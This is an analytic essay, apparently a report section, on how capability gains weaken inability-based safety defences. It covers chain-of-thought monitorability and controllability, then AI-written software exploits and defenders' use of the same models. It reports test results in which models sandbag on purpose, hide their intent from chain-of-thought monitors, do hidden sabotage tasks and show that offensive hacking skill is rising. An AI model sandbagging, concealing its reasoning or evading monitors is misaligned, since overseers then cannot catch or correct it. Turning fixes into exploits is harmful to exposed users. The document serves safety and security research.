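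OpenAI has tried to keep the chain of thought informative by rewarding the outcome of a model's reasoning and not supervising the reasoning itself. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that training therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to hide a bad aim in its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users largely to protect it from such pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends more work on monitoring chains of thought, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known way of overseeing AI.

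### Two inabilities

Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two reasons why the defence works, and both are inabilities:

1. The model cannot do hard tasks without writing out the steps.
2. The model cannot shape what it writes, even when somebody instructs it to.

Language models need to write out some calculations because they can only do a limited number of consecutive steps between one token and the next. To choose each token, a model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. If a calculation needs more steps, the model has to store an intermediate result somewhere, and it can use the text for this. People have the same trouble when they multiply two four-digit numbers without paper. The limit rises if developers add layers or if training enables each layer to do more.

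No comparable limit prevents a model from shaping its chain of thought. Models happened to lack this skill, called controllability, and nobody knows exactly why.

A model can gain the ability to plan without writing while still being unable to control the wording of its chain of thought, or the reverse. Suppose an agent is told to repair a payment program but also plans to weaken it. If it can work out the plan without writing, its chain of thought may mention only the repair, even though it can't control its wording. If it has to write the plan down but can word it freely, the monitor may mistake the plan for something harmless.

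Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of harmful plans need to be written down, 90% of the plans a model writes down are recognisable, and the monitor detects 95% of those. It then catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 77%, of all harmful plans. If only half of the plans need to be written down, or only half of the written plans are recognisable, the figure drops to 43%. If both shares fall to half, the monitor catches 24%, even though it still detects 95% of the recognisable written plans.

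Schulz (2025) builds a safety argument with a similar structure. A developer would show that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and that a monitor would detect any dangerous capabilities that the chain of thought adds. Schulz intends this for models so capable that developers can no longer simply claim they are incapable of harm, but the first part is still a claim about what the model cannot do. The second could fail if the model's written language drifts from ordinary English, or if the model conceals its reasoning in innocent text.

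*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports monitoring failures in four open models, even where the models needed the written reasoning to reach their answers.

### Tasks that models solve without writing

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began measuring how much models can do without writing any reasoning before they answer. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others, including Greenblatt, extended this work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), under the same restriction on 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and software tool use.

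Their measure is the no-chain-of-thought time horizon, the length of task, in typical human working time, that a model gets right half the time under these conditions. They found it by fitting a curve, which one can write as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the model's success rate on tasks that take a person *t* minutes, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the success rate is one half.

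GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, but it can sometimes solve longer tasks. If *β* were 1 (an invented value), a model with this horizon would solve 75% of one-minute tasks and 9% of half-hour tasks. That 9% would matter to a developer who relies on a model being unable to plan something without writing it down, because one success may be enough.

The horizon doubled every 373 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Part of the uncertainty comes from the human times. The researchers had existing measurements for some tasks and ran small trials for others, but used a model to estimate the rest. So they also measured tasks by the fewest tokens OpenAI's o3-mini had to write to solve them, instead of by human time. On that scale, GPT-5.5 could solve problems without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure doubled every 437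 days, fairly close to the first estimate.

If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough to plan a long deception or to decide to cooperate with other copies of the model, but 25 minutes would allow much more.

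These figures describe what a model could do unseen, and Ward and colleagues do not claim that current models hide anything. Many models write out reasoning they don't need. The measurements could also understate this ability, since models trained to reason at length may do badly when forced to answer immediately. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems with no reasoning, but 51% when meaningless text came before its answer. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from such text. However, some questions in the larger study test memory more than reasoning, which makes the horizon a less exact guide to hidden planning.

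### CoT-Control

Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) tested the other inability in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. They worked with OpenAI, which published the results in March. Their test, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with a harmless instruction about the form of the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, ending every sentence with a given word, or reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". A model passes if its chain of thought obeys the instruction.

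The researchers chose harmless instructions because they could not test the real danger directly. Current models seem to have little incentive to hide their reasoning, and a model told to hide it may fail for reasons other than lack of ability, such as a tendency to report what it is doing.

The 13 models followed instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding a word, between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this as reassuring, since a model that cannot avoid a word probably cannot disguise a plan either. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding was not the cause. The problem was also not a general weakness at following instructions, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions in 61.9% of its final answers but in only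 2.7% of its chains of thought.

| Change | Effect on controllability |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Rises, but levels off among the largest |
| Longer reasoning | Falls |
| More reinforcement learning | Falls, by a factor of more than ten in one small model |
| Harder problem | Tends to fall |
| Model told that someone monitors or tests it | Rises by up to 4 percentage points |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Chen and colleagues followed one open 7-billion-parameter model through this stage. They also found that reasoning training reduced controllability in four families of models.

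The first three rows of the table count against premise 2 of the general argument, that the missing skill arrives as general capability rises. A developer can usually raise a model's mathematics score by making the model larger, letting it reason for longer, or giving it more reinforcement learning, but only the increase in size made the chain of thought easier to control. Knowing that a new model scored ten points higher on a combined index is therefore not enough to tell whether its controllability has gone up or down. At the time, newer Claude models had less controllability than older ones.

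Other results also count against treating capability as a single quantity. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* reports that models that reason more effectively about mathematics often follow instructions less well, especially in long outputs. Ward and colleagues compared the horizons of models with and without written reasoning. With it, horizons doubled every 182 days on software tasks, about twice as fast as without it. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to developers having gained more since GPT-4 from written reasoning than from what a model can do between one token and the next. So for some years, models became more capable in a way that made them more dependent on text a monitor could read.

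The obvious objection to CoT-Control is that writing in lowercase letters is very different from deception. In a discussion of the study, one reader worried more about models that steer their reasoning towards plausible excuses. The researchers replied that this should be harder than avoiding a word, and that models had done worse on the more demanding instructions in their test. Another reader pointed to SHADE-Arena, a test in which models attempt a secret side task under monitoring, where success rose from 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. If those figures are right, models were already getting better at completing secret tasks while they remained poor at obeying rules about letters. But control over the chain of thought is only one of many reasons a side task can succeed.

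The researchers called themselves "cautiously optimistic" and said they did not understand why controllability was low. They also found that a model has less control over its chain of thought when it needs that chain of thought to get the right answer. On an easy problem, the model can find the answer without writing, so it can write almost anything and still answer correctly. The inability to reason without writing and the inability to control the chain of thought are therefore separate but connected, because a model that can do more without writing needs less of its text to reach the answer.

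### GPT-6 Astra in ordinary use

Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI measures it with tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues designed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The model does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

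OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's on these tests, even though nobody had told Astra to hide anything. Most of the difference is because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing, before it acts. When its chains of thought were as long as Sol's, the difference mostly disappeared, though it remained in a few tests, including one on destructive actions.

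Monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this gain is real, since Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Another part came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra was worse at concealing the leak. Monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. This result matters more because OpenAI uses this kind of monitor in practice.

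The changes in the two underlying abilities were larger. OpenAI ran part of CoT-Control on Astra, and AISI carried out its own tests.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon without written reasoning, competition mathematics (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the reasoning obeyed, 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about the reasoning obeyed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |

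A rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings. At the rates Ward and colleagues measured in different subjects, that rise would have taken between 2 and 3.25 years. AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high, because Astra may have met some of the problems in training. The comparison with the earlier trend is also rough, since AISI used only mathematics problems.

OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length because short ones are easier to control, and Astra's habit of writing less would otherwise have raised its score by itself. One example from the system card shows how large the change is. Astra was instructed to think about anything except the question, which asked for the name of a historical official. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. Naming an official takes memory rather than a chain of steps, so the example is better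 evidence of control over the text than of hidden reasoning.

AISI also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's, though a reader could generally follow it. Outsiders see only summaries of the reasoning, and in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### When testers told the model to evade monitoring

In one group of tests, OpenAI told the models to sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than they could. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but under 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

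OpenAI then tested the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which also sees the model's actions. This layer caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice questions, even when nobody had asked them to hide it. The weakness on these questions predates Astra, since a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret.

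Sabotage was easier to detect. Testers gave the models an ordinary coding job along with a hidden task, such as switching off monitoring. Astra evaded chain-of-thought-only monitors much more often than Sol did, but it hardly ever evaded a specialised monitor that also checked its actions. OpenAI's own monitoring system did worse than the specialised one and sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the top priority that would alert the security team.

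When testers told Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor of its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When they also mentioned the monitor, without asking Astra to avoid it, the monitor caught substantially fewer. A second monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all. The result shows that Astra tends to reveal less in its chain of thought when told about a monitor, even without being asked to. It does not show a tendency to start attacks, because Astra seldom attacked the decoy unless testers told it to.

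OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. Its test required the model to solve a mathematical problem secretly while working on software. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output, far too much to do without writing. Astra solved some that Sol could not solve in the same test, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time. A monitor in ordinary use would not have such a specific target.

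OpenAI infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. That may understate the risk, because a harmful plan can consist mostly of innocent-looking steps, with one short step that gives it away. A model could write out the innocent-looking steps openly, and it would need no hidden code if it could do the incriminating step without writing it down. Its unwritten reasoning would then have to cover only that step, which may be much shorter than the whole task.

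### Capability or architecture

OpenAI says it is still investigating why controllability rose. In its system card, it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought caused the rise, and "quite confident" that architectural changes did not. It also reports that controllability rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning. Pachocki likewise attributes the decline in monitorability to general progress, because models now do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. He adds a cause more closely related to training: reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, tools and other models, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

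The rival explanation is recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes the same text through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. This adds consecutive steps that don't appear in the chain of thought, so it loosens the limit that forces a model to write its reasoning down. Around the time of the release, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used the technique in Astra. Greenblatt said that it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He accepted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited, but his main concern was that developers would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely without words.

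Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report very bad if true, but after the reply he described the change as minor and urged companies to go no further.

The factor of two can't be compared directly with the more than eightfold growth in the horizon, because they measure different things. Nobody knows how many minutes of human work an extra layer corresponds to, and a modest increase in depth might let a model solve a whole new class of problems. The system card also doesn't compare models with and without the change, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's confidence is justified.

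Better evidence for the capability explanation comes from Chen and colleagues, who had found that models control their reasoning better on easy problems. If Astra can do far more without writing, many test questions that earlier models had to work through in writing are now easy for it, leaving it free to write as instructed. This would explain why both abilities rose together. Control should also weaken on problems too hard to solve without writing, and AISI did find much less control over longer stretches of reasoning. But the link between easy problems and control would also exist if recurrent depth had produced the extra ability, so it doesn't show which of the two was the cause.

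Capability alone also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning reduced controllability in the models that Chen and colleagues studied but, according to OpenAI, increased it in Astra. Larger models had more control in the earlier study too, but the effect levelled off, and those results gave no sign that the effect of reinforcement learning would reverse. A change in how OpenAI trains its models may therefore be responsible, even if nobody graded the chain of thought directly. Chen and colleagues tentatively gave a similar explanation for the higher scores of older Claude models, which they attributed to training pressure on the chain of thought.

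The dispute matters because the causes call for different responses. If the change was an accident of training, the developer can reverse it in the next model. If it came from recurrent depth, companies can agree to limit that depth. If it came from general progress, other companies' models should show the same change as they improve, and a developer could avoid it only by giving up some of the ability it wants. More than one explanation may be true, and the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

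### From reassurance to warning in six months

OpenAI published the reassuring results in March 2026 and the Astra results in September. March's top score of 15.4% is not directly comparable with September's 60.9%, because the later figure covers only question-answering tasks and one range of lengths. Within that range, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Control was rising before Astra, but a developer who saw only the 1.7% would have had little reason to expect 60.9% two models later.

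This is enough to show that low controllability was not a lasting property of reasoning models. It also shows the danger of relying on a pattern that nobody can explain. Reinforcement learning had reduced controllability in every model family the researchers checked, so a developer could easily have expected more training to make models safer. The researchers, however, said that low controllability might not persist and urged companies to keep measuring it as an early warning.

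Results from three models at one company cannot show how fast controllability will rise in other companies' models, or that general capability drives it. The March result was correct for the models it covered. Astra's record does not show that it conceals its aims, since most of the undetected behaviour followed explicit instructions. OpenAI's other tests found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, although some of the evidence comes from simulations that Astra may have recognised as tests.

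Chain-of-thought monitoring has lost some of its value but is still useful. A monitor that also sees actions still catches most sabotage, because switching off a safeguard leaves a visible trace however little the model writes. Sandbagging leaves no such trace, so the chain of thought was the main evidence of intent, and Astra's new abilities weaken monitoring most here. Pachocki hopes to supplement chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors trained on a model's activations, as some content filters already are. These would not depend on what the model writes, but they are at an early stage. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond "a limit" without new evidence of safety. It does not say what the limit is, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra already is to it.

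## Software attacks: scarce skill as a defence

Everyday computer security relies heavily on few people having the skill to attack it, much as chain-of-thought monitoring relies on limits to what models can do. Large programs nearly always contain flaws, but an attacker needs an exploit to use one, meaning code or data that turns the flaw into a way in. Exploits for well-protected software have usually taken experts days or weeks to write, and such experts are rare.

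In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, openly says it had accepted that it could not eliminate exploits. It tried instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and so valuable that even those attackers would hesitate to use one casually.

### Friction and barriers in ordinary software

Scarce skill also protects organisations that have few other defences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) suggests that 10% of devices may still lack a security fix four months after its release, and that criminals probably have no shortage of victims among the world's tens of millions of small firms. However, the criminals' labour is limited. Programs can already encrypt or copy a victim's files automatically, but someone has to manually move from one machine to the next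 and find the backups.

Attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was, which puts users at risk until they install it. These users have had some protection because attackers needed skill and time to turn the fix into an exploit. Closed source software takes more work to attack because an attacker must first reconstruct what the program does.

| Protection | What stops the attacker | Type |
|---|---|---|
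| Outdated systems that nobody has attacked yet | Shortage of skilled labour | Friction |
| Delay between a fix and its installation | Skill and time needed to write an exploit | Friction |
| Closed source code | Skill and time needed to reconstruct the program | Friction |
| Layers that make an attack longer | Patience and money | Friction |
| Random memory layout | A location the attacker cannot guess | Barrier, unless another flaw reveals the location |
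| A design that closes off one kind of attack | The route no longer exists | Barrier against that route only |
| Encryption and digital signatures | Computing power | Barrier |

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. They write that language models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly, so some layers of defence that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible" may need re-examining. They say protections that rely mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries", while those that "impose hard barriers (like KASLR or W^X)" remain important. Their forecast is cautious, and they don't name any protection that relies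 mainly on friction.

KASLR puts the kernel, the core of the operating system, at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can change memory does not know what they are changing. W^X lets a program write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both, which stops attackers from simply writing in their own code and running it.

Neither KASLR nor W^X is a hard barrier in every situation. KASLR works only if the attacker cannot learn where the kernel is, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview used a separate flaw to find out. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two to four flaws to take full control of a Linux system on which it already had an ordinary user's access. W^X does not stop an attacker from running pieces of code already in memory in a new order, which the model did in an attack on the FreeBSD operating system. Both protections stop an attacker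 who has only one suitable flaw, but they only slow down one who can easily find more.

The effect of better models can be large when an attack needs several flaws. Suppose an attacker has to get through three layers and finds a way through each with a probability of 10%. The whole attack then works once in 1,000 tries. If a better model raises the probability for each layer to 50%, the attack works once in eight tries, so a fivefold improvement in skill makes success 125 times as likely. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the layers are independent.)

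Layered defences still stopped Mythos Preview in some tests. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them that way. In Firefox, outside researchers had several times escaped the sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, by tampering with certain shared objects. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each flaw separately. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports finding many attempts by models to use this route in the logs, and says the change blocked them.

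A barrier protects only the parts of a program that it covers. The FreeBSD flaw was 17 years old and in code that the usual protections happened not to cover. Carlini and colleagues think people overlook such places because they assume somebody has already checked them. That assumption also depends on how much skilled labour is available, and a model can check every important file.

### Measuring the ability to write exploits

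In one experiment, Anthropic gave its models flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so none of these exploits would have taken over a real user's computer.

Cheng and colleagues published results from three broader tests in May 2026.

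| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 fixed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages | Full control of V8 for 21 flaws | None for any other model in the same set-up |
| ExploitGym | 898 fixed flaws in V8, Linux and other open-source software, two hours each | 157 successes | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | 12 programs that manage cryptocurrency, eight tries each | $35 million stolen in simulation | About $20 million for the next best model |

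The scores are not comparable, because the tests gave the models different amounts of help and left different protections active. ExploitBench supplied both the flaw and its fix, but kept V8's sandbox running. ExploitGym also told the model about the flaw, and its standard version switched off security protections. Even so, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in only 17% of cases, though it broke in another way in 69 more cases. The SCONE-bench total depends heavily on a few valuable targets, so the 75% lead in dollars over the next model does not show how much more skilled the leading model is.

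Outside researchers built ExploitBench and checked Anthropic's results. Another model did gain full control for two of the 41 flaws, but only with tools that are not public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) is more sceptical about Mythos Preview's lead, reporting that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. If so, Anthropic's model is less exceptional than it appeared, but defences based on scarce skill are weaker, because more attackers already have the means to get past them.

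Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to write exploits, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Their account supports premise 2, that models gain the missing skill as their general capability rises, more directly than the evidence on controllability does. But this is a developer's explanation of its own model, and outsiders cannot inspect the training.

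### Attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into a company takes more than one exploit. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

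AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the later version also finished a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's lead on this test was short.

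AISI made the networks easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them, the usual defensive software was missing, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside. Companies with such networks have relied most on skilled attackers being busy elsewhere, and the work of moving through a network used to limit what criminals could do.

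AISI also measures how long a hacking task can be, in expert working time, before the best models fall below 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. The length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

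These estimates are rough. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure its limit. AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

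### Cheaper exploits and shorter delays

How safe users are before they install a fix depends on how fast attackers can turn that fix into an exploit. Anthropic tested this with recent fixes. Its Mythos Preview model built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows kernel fixes, even though it had no source code for the kernel. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company turned off their safeguards.

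Epoch AI provided independent evidence in October 2026. It gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. Even a user who installed every update on the day of release would have been exposed until the fixes shipped. This result matters more for premise 3 than anything measured on Mythos Preview, because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

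Anthropic's own costs are similar. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a serious 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser problems. A complicated Linux exploit cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. These figures cover running the model, but not the salaries of the people who set up the work and checked the results. Nobody has published a comparable series of real attackers' costs over several years.

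Researchers do have records of real attacks for measuring delays, though these are difficult to interpret. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses the Zero Day Clock, a database that compares the date a flaw became public with the date of its first known exploit. The median delay fell from 771 days for flaws published in 2018 to zero for those published in 2025 and 2026. The paper acknowledges that the data do not prove AI caused the drop.

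Part of the fall must come from the method. The data end on 1 July 2026, so a flaw published in 2025 could show a delay of at most 18 months, or about 550 days. Recent flaws whose first exploit will appear in 2027 or 2028 are not in the figures yet, and adding them may raise the median for 2025. The method does not explain the whole fall, since many recent flaws did have exploits on the first day.

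Other studies give very different delays. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), Charrier and Weiner found an average of 5 days for flaws published in 2023. Householder and colleagues measured the delay until exploit code became public, and found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91, a gap that a few very long delays can produce. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* adds that the date of the first attack is rarely public, so attackers may often have started earlier than the records show. Most of the flaws in Charrier and Weiner's study were zero-days, which attackers use before a fix exists. Delays were therefore already short before models could write good exploits, at least for the flaws that attackers most wanted.

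Individual cases show more clearly that models are supplying skill that attackers lack. Lawfare describes a real attacker who gave vague, unskilled instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Claude often worked out the missing steps itself, from finding possible weaknesses to collecting the victim's data. Lawfare thinks the same person could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on the user's own computer.

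But many attackers never needed rare skill. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites findings by the American company Verizon that attackers exploited software flaws in 20% of breaches, misused passwords or other login details in 22%, and used phishing in 16%. Attacks that exploit flaws still rely heavily on known ones that victims have not fixed. Exploits that are easier to make therefore add to an existing threat, and a company that fixes every flaw can still lose its data through a stolen password.

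### Defenders with the same models

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to search Firefox for security flaws before attackers could get a comparable model. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It fixed 423 flaws in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old.

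Mozilla assigns a high rating based on how the program fails, without building an exploit. A real attack on Firefox usually needs several flaws, so a flaw with a high rating may not be enough on its own to take over a computer. Fixing the 271 flaws is best understood as removing parts that attackers could have used in such an attack.

Mozilla argues that making flaws easier to find favours defenders in the long run. Attackers used to be able to spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed, but they lose that advantage if a model can find everything an expert can. Mozilla adds that the number of flaws is finite and that the model has found none that an elite human researcher could not have found. New code brings new flaws, though, and Mozilla concedes that programs written with AI may become too complicated for people to understand. The company plans to check each change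 as programmers make it.

Fixing the flaws took a lot of work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, while many smaller projects have only a few volunteers. As of April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws that Anthropic's team had found with Mythos Preview. Part of the delay came from Anthropic having experts confirm serious findings before reporting them.

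The best evidence beyond a single company comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give a group of large American firms and other organisations access to Mythos Preview. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the programme.

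The share fell because firms disclosed more flaws. Mosk found no change in the number that attackers exploited. Suppose a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws, of which attackers exploited 14, or 1.4%. If it now discloses 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.5%. The firms may have removed many flaws that attackers would have found later, or many that nobody would ever have used. It was reasonable to fear that more disclosures would lead to more exploitation, and Mosk's result shows that they did not. But the result comes from a period when defenders had the strongest model and most attackers did not, so it cannot show what happens when both sides have it.

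Firms without access to the model also gained something, because human experts moved to software it had not searched. Mosk found that after the launch, independent researchers who had searched only the Glasswing firms' programs, often for a reward, reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

### When installing fixes stays slow

Finding a flaw helps users only after the software's maker has fixed it and the users have installed the fix. Mosk could see when companies published fixes but not when users installed them. Every published fix also gives attackers a hint about the flaw, so attackers get more hints as defenders find more flaws and publish fixes for them.

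How quickly users install fixes therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the share of devices without a fix falls by a constant percentage each day and reaches 10% after 120 days, in line with the estimate of 10% after four months. After *t* days, the share is 10^(−*t*/120). If attackers have an exploit ready after *T* days, the average device spends about 52 × 10^(−*T*/120) days exposed to it. The table compares this with a product whose share falls to 10% in 12 days.

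| Time attackers need | 90% of devices fixed after 120 days | 90% of devices fixed after 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 35 days of exposure | about 2 hours |
| 1 day | 51 days | about 4 days |

Faster attackers increase slow updaters' exposure by almost half. Fast updaters' exposure grows by a much larger proportion, because they used to be almost finished updating before an exploit appeared, but they remain far safer. Slow updaters' exposure to any one flaw cannot grow much more, since attackers cannot take less than zero days to exploit it. They face a greater danger from attackers exploiting more flaws. Before Glasswing began, attackers exploited about one in 70 of the participating firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. If that share was low partly because experts' time was scarce, exploits at $1,000 each could raise it considerably.

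In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the American policy institute IAPS expects attackers to gain because they have stronger incentives than defenders and face fewer obstacles to automating their work. A criminal can tolerate a failed attack, for example, while a hospital has to test an update before using it on medical equipment. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, as they did with earlier tools that search for flaws automatically, but warn that attackers could have it at first.

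Both forecasts may be right about different users. Someone whose browser updates itself benefits from Mozilla's 423 fixes within days or weeks. The owner of an old router that no longer receives updates doesn't benefit, and attackers may learn how to break into it from fixes to other products that share some of its code. Carlini and colleagues advise software makers to release fixes sooner and users to switch on automatic updates. Owners of equipment that the maker no longer supports have to replace it or shield it from attackers, for instance by taking it off the internet.

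## Why tests on small models mislead

Anthropic could measure how well Mythos Preview attacks software because it owned the model. Most researchers who test defences have no such access, so they work with much smaller models. These cost less to run and far less to train, and anyone can download an open one, inspect its parameters and retrain it. A downloaded model also stays the same, so another team can repeat the experiment a year later. Companies update closed models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues note, and often patch them once somebody reports an attack, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

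Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, want academics to concentrate on open models for these reasons. They add that nobody yet knows how to make even a 7-billion-parameter model robust, so researchers can still learn a lot from small ones.

Small models are useful for finding flaws, because a defence that fails against a weak attacker will probably fail against a strong one. But if the weak attacker fails, the defence may have stopped it, or the attacker may never have been capable of the attack. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the related objection that results from simplified settings may soon be obsolete because many attacks now use language models, which keep improving.

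### The floor effect

A floor effect occurs when a test result is near zero because the subject is too weak for the task, with or without the defence. Attacks with many steps are especially prone to it because one mistake can spoil the attempt. If an attack has *n* steps and the attacker completes each independently with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. The table shows the results for ten steps, and its last column adds a defence that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

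| Success per step | Whole attack, no defence | Chance of seeing no success in 200 trials | Whole attack, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 82% | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
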